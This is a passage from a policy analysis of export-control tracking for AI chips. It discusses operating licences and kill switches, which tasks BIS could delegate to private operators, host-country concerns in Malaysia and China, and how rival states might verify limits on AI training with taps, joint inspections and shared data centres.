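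Foster has not yet introduced the bill, so its design is open. A server could send each chip a signed message containing the chip's identity and an expiry date. The chip's firmware would check the signature and refuse to work without a valid message. To keep working, the chip would need a new message before the old one expired.

This would make smuggling much less attractive, because a diverted chip would soon be useless unless the smuggler could defeat the firmware. It would also make the operator's mistakes much more expensive. Take the earlier example of a system that wrongly flags 0.5% of honest chips. If it only reports them, their owners have to answer some questions. If it stops them, the damage can spread to other chips, because large training jobs use thousands of chips in step and one failure can interrupt the whole job. If the errors fall at random, the chance that a job with 1,000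 chips includes at least one wrongly stopped chip is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

In practice the errors would often cluster at sites with poor connections, so they would affect fewer jobs but harm the owners of those sites more.

An operating licence that needs regular renewal also lets the operator stop a chip by doing nothing, whereas an ordinary kill switch works only if somebody sends a command. A power cut, a cyberattack or a bankruptcy can interrupt renewals and have the same effect. A rule that the operator may not disable chips without BIS's approval would therefore not be enough. BIS would also have to require the operator to renew every licence that BIS has not told it to refuse.

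Longer licences make outages less disruptive but give smugglers more time to use a chip. Suppose that licences last 30 days and chips try to renew them after 15. An outage of up to 15 days would not stop any legitimate users' chips, but a smuggler whose chip had just renewed could use it for another 30 days. If licences lasted two days and chips tried to renew them after one, the smuggler would have at most two days, but an outage of little more than a day would begin to stop legitimate users' chips. Checking licences only when a chip starts up would reduce this disruption, because chips in the middle of a job would keep running. A smuggled chip would still need a valid licence to restart, since it has to lose power on its way to China.

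BIS could also divide the power among several issuers. If a chip needed signatures from any two of three, one dishonest issuer could not stop a compliant chip or keep a smuggled one running, and compliant chips would keep running if one issuer went offline. The company that measures locations should preferably not be an issuer, because it could then act on its own errors before anyone noticed them.

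The legal limits are tighter as well. An operator that decides to stop a chip imposes a penalty before BIS has seen the evidence, much as the horseracing authority does with fines. A later appeal can't restore a month of lost computing. If Congress gave that decision directly to a private operator, BIS might not be able to take it back by regulation, at least on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. Foster's bill should give the decision to BIS. A BIS official would order the refusal of named chips, with written reasons, and the owner would have a chance to respond before the order except in an emergency.

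### Which jobs BIS can hand over

In this table, "share" means a private firm does most of the work, but BIS either does part of it or approves the result before it affects anyone. The divisions are inferences from the cases above and the FAA's experience, since no statute divides chip tracking this way.

| Job | Delegate, share or keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Putting keys in chips | Delegate to the designer | Only the designer controls the hardware, though BIS needs its own copy of the public keys |
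| Running landmarks | Delegate | This is measurement, and BIS can repeat it from a few servers of its own |
| Estimating locations | Delegate | BIS can recalculate the answer if it receives the original timings |
| Calibrating landmarks | Share | The operator knows the networks, but the curve affects which owners look guilty |
| Keeping the registry | Share | A firm can maintain it, but BIS can't replace the firm without a complete copy |
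| Sorting alerts | Share | BIS can't read every alert, but needs to sample the dismissed ones |
| Routine inspections | Share | Private firms can make most visits, while BIS makes enough to keep its skills |
| Sending routine renewals of operating licences | Share | Several issuers can do this automatically, but none should be able to refuse on its own |
| Setting the standard | Keep | Private experts can draft it, but it binds their competitors |
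| Accrediting and removing operators | Keep | An operator that can't lose its position is not subordinate to BIS |
| Choosing how to test the operator | Keep | The tests fail if the operator knows about them in advance |
| Deciding that a holder broke the rules | Keep | The decision can cost a company its licence or its shipments |
| Criminal investigation and punishment | Keep | Federal rules reserve criminal investigations for officials, and courts disagree about private penalties |
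| Ordering a chip to stop | Keep | The harm is immediate, and a later appeal can't undo it |

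## Whether other countries accept the operator

BIS can choose an operator without asking Malaysia or Brazil, but the operator can't do much in either country without its cooperation. The data centre has to let the landmarks' messages through its firewall, inspectors need permission to enter the building, and the host government can forbid both.

### What host governments and customers fear

A chip registry shows how much computing power a country has and where it is. For a commercial data centre, this information may interest only competitors, but armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study of possible treaties by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that some agreements will have to cover such secret work. It describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, since the openness a state needs to prove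 compliance may also make it less secure. How much is exposed depends on the system. A landmark server 500 km away can locate a chip only roughly, whereas the registry holds its address, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also shows how heavily the chip is being used.

An American operator also has to obey American law, whatever it has promised its customers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can make communications and cloud-computing companies hand over data they control, even if the servers are abroad. That law may not cover a tracking operator, but the June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Secretary demand chip records. Storing the records in Kuala Lumpur would protect them only if no American company had access. A Malaysian operator would be harder to compel, though BIS could still threaten its clients' supply of chips.

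Customers may also suspect that a tracking system hides a way to disable their chips. Locating a chip by timing its reply doesn't require one, but a customer can't easily confirm that none exists. The published Fleet Intelligence code doesn't cover the firmware inside the chip, which Nvidia can change with an update. A buyer who expects to use a chip for five years also has to consider future laws. Infobae notes that the current bill would let the United States locate diverted chips but not switch them off. Representative Foster's planned bill on operating licences would go further.

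### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulators cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia could already track, locate and remotely disable its chips. According to China Daily (2025), the regulators asked for supporting documents under Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information.

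The public accusation is weak evidence of a backdoor, since it relied on unnamed experts and not on a test of the chip. China also had a commercial reason to make its companies wary of American chips. But the regulators cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking at a time when the Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction. A foreign government can therefore use a tracking proposal against American chips long before it becomes law.

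Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia contrasted such features with optional software that the user controls.

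Nvidia's denial covered access and control, but the regulators had also asked about tracking. By December Nvidia had demonstrated location software, which doesn't contradict the denial because it needs no control over the chip. Nvidia is now requiring foreign neoclouds to install Fleet Intelligence, which makes the distinction between hidden features and optional software harder to maintain, and a customer could reasonably wonder what else Nvidia might make compulsory.

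### Malaysia's request for more information

Malaysia had almost the opposite complaint in 2026. On 30 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share what it knew about them, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The next day he told parliament that he had also asked the United States for a list of importers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Customs officials wanted the names so they could keep records and check whether equipment later left the country.

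*Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, in The Straits Times, reports that Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres name their end users. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country, although The Rakyat Post reported that the government admits it has no specific law to stop re-exports. A permit rule is hard to enforce if customs doesn't know which chips came in. Gigabyte could use serial numbers to trace the rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a Malaysian buyer, so the manufacturer had information that the Malaysian government lacked.

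Singapore made a similar complaint, that it had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. These governments seem more worried that Washington won't tell them what it learns than that it will learn too much. BIS could give each host government the registry entries for its territory. American law keeps export information confidential, but the Commerce Secretary can release it if he finds that doing so is in the national interest. He might withhold entries under investigation, in case a corrupt official warned the suspect.

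Malaysia's cooperation has limits. According to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said his government would reject conditions that kept China from investing and producing chips there. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The ministers were also under pressure when they spoke. Nvidia had just halted shipments, and The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) put approved investment in data centres and AI infrastructure since 2021 at 385.7 billion ringgit. The ministers' statements are therefore better evidence of what Malaysia would accept to get chips than of what it would choose freely.

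### The clause on data-localisation and privacy laws

Data-localisation laws require companies to keep certain data inside a country or restrict its transfer abroad. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Under Huizenga's June text, the Secretary must explain, when proposing regulations, how they can apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and must allow flexibility where those laws call for a different approach.

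The clause does not exempt these countries. It leaves to the regulations whether the original timings may stay abroad, whether a local company may be the operator, and how much information BIS must receive. It does not address what happens if a country forbids sending BIS even a yes-or-no answer.

If Malaysia banned the export of detailed location data, a server there could keep the timings and tell BIS only whether each chip was in the right country. BIS couldn't then recalculate a suspicious result itself, so it would need permission to examine a random sample of timings in Malaysia. The Secretary could also rely on site audits there, because the text lets him vary the mechanism by region.

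But his power to demand chip records has no exception for foreign privacy laws, so an operator might have to break one country's law to obey another's. He must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but only for the enhanced mechanisms that he may require after later reviews. A host government that wants firmer protection would have to negotiate it with the United States.

### Agreements between rival states

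Under the Chip Security Act, the United States would set conditions and other countries would decide whether to buy. In an agreement between rivals, each side would have to check the other. For example, if the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very large AI models, American data centres would need inspecting too, but the Act's June text exempts chips inside the United States. Neither government would trust results from the other country's operator, whether that was Nvidia or a Chinese company.

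Knowing where chips are would also be only part of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. Landmarks can help account for known chips, but they can't find a secret data centre full of Chinese-made chips that never respond to their signals. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers may learn to spread training over many small data centres, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well.

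To check declared uses, both sides could rely on equipment they have examined together. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with what the owner declared. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. Engineers could add both to existing chips. Relying on security features inside the chips would instead require China to trust an American supplier, and might mean replacing chips that aren't secure enough.

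Each side would still worry that the other had tampered with the taps. Suppose the host supplies 20, and the visiting engineers choose ten at random to take apart and install the rest. If the host has tampered with three, the chance that all three escape examination is:

(10 ÷ 20) × (9 ÷ 19) × (8 ÷ 18) ≈ 11%

The engineers therefore have about an 89% chance of opening at least one bad device, but they must also recognise the tampering and then guard the installed taps. This method requires less trust in the other government but depends more on the engineers' skill. It is also far from ready, because suitable taps and sensors may still have to be designed and built.

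The taps might reveal a company's model or a government's secrets, so the two sides would want a check that reports only whether the owner kept the rule. They could jointly guard a small computing cluster that reruns randomly chosen parts of the declared work and reports only whether the results match. Harack and colleagues propose a similar data centre, which both sides would verify and could put on neutral ground. The two sides would have to trust its hardware and code, and make sure the data they gave it came from the real project.

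Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a comparable check for plutonium in sealed containers. The check would show only a pass or a fail. The three built prototypes but never used them to verify an agreement.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal confidential information if one side chooses the questions freely. Malaysia covers about 330,000 square kilometres. If BIS could ask whether a chip's registered address was in one half of the country, then in one half of that half, and so on, 19 answers would narrow the location to less than a square kilometre. The governments would therefore need to agree on the questions in advance.

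Mixed inspection teams are a much more mature idea. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have run a joint agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear sites. A Chinese-American team could count chips and check seals in the same way. Each government would mainly have to trust its own inspectors, provided the host let them see everything. But inspectors can't tell by looking what a chip is computing, and they can't visit a site they don't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest also gathering information through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on the staff's loyalty and ability to lie.

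A neutral international body could run the inspections or the shared data centre. This would help countries that lack their own experts, but everyone would have to trust the body's staff, its funders and the country where it is based. Such bodies exist for nuclear and chemical weapons but not for AI.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

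### One data centre under three operators

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 8,000 Nvidia chips and rents some of them to Chinese companies under American licences. If 400 of the chips stop responding to the tracking system, who finds out and who can hide it depends on which organisation runs that system.

| | American operator | Malaysian operator with servers in Malaysia | Operator under a joint board |
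|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the full records | BIS, and Malaysia if BIS shares them | Malaysia, with BIS seeing results and samples | Both governments |
| Who could keep the silence quiet | The operator or BIS | The operator or Malaysia | The operator, if it deceives both governments |
| Whose legal orders it must obey | Mainly American | Mainly Malaysian | Depends on the agreement and where it is based |
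| What a Chinese tenant might fear | American access to its records | American access through samples | American members of the board |
| How soon it could start | Soonest, since Nvidia's software is already running | After a local firm has servers, staff and BIS approval | Last, after the governments negotiate the terms |

If the operator were American, Malaysian customs might not hear about the missing chips until the chips had left port. A Malaysian operator could alert customs at once, but it might be slow to tell BIS, because Malaysia wants to keep its data-centre investment and its Chinese customers.

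A joint board avoids relying on one government, but it could become deadlocked. The operator should therefore send every serious alert to both governments at the same time, without waiting for the board to agree. Either government could then start an inquiry alone. For enforcement actions such as stopping chips, however, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several parties.

For Malaysia, a local operator that alerts both governments automatically is probably the best compromise. Johari has asked for information, not a say in how BIS runs its system, and BIS could check the operator's readings using a few landmarks in Singapore. If the United States and China agreed to limit what a data centre in Shanghai could compute, neither would accept an operator that answered only to the other. They would need a joint operator and verification equipment that doesn't exist yet.
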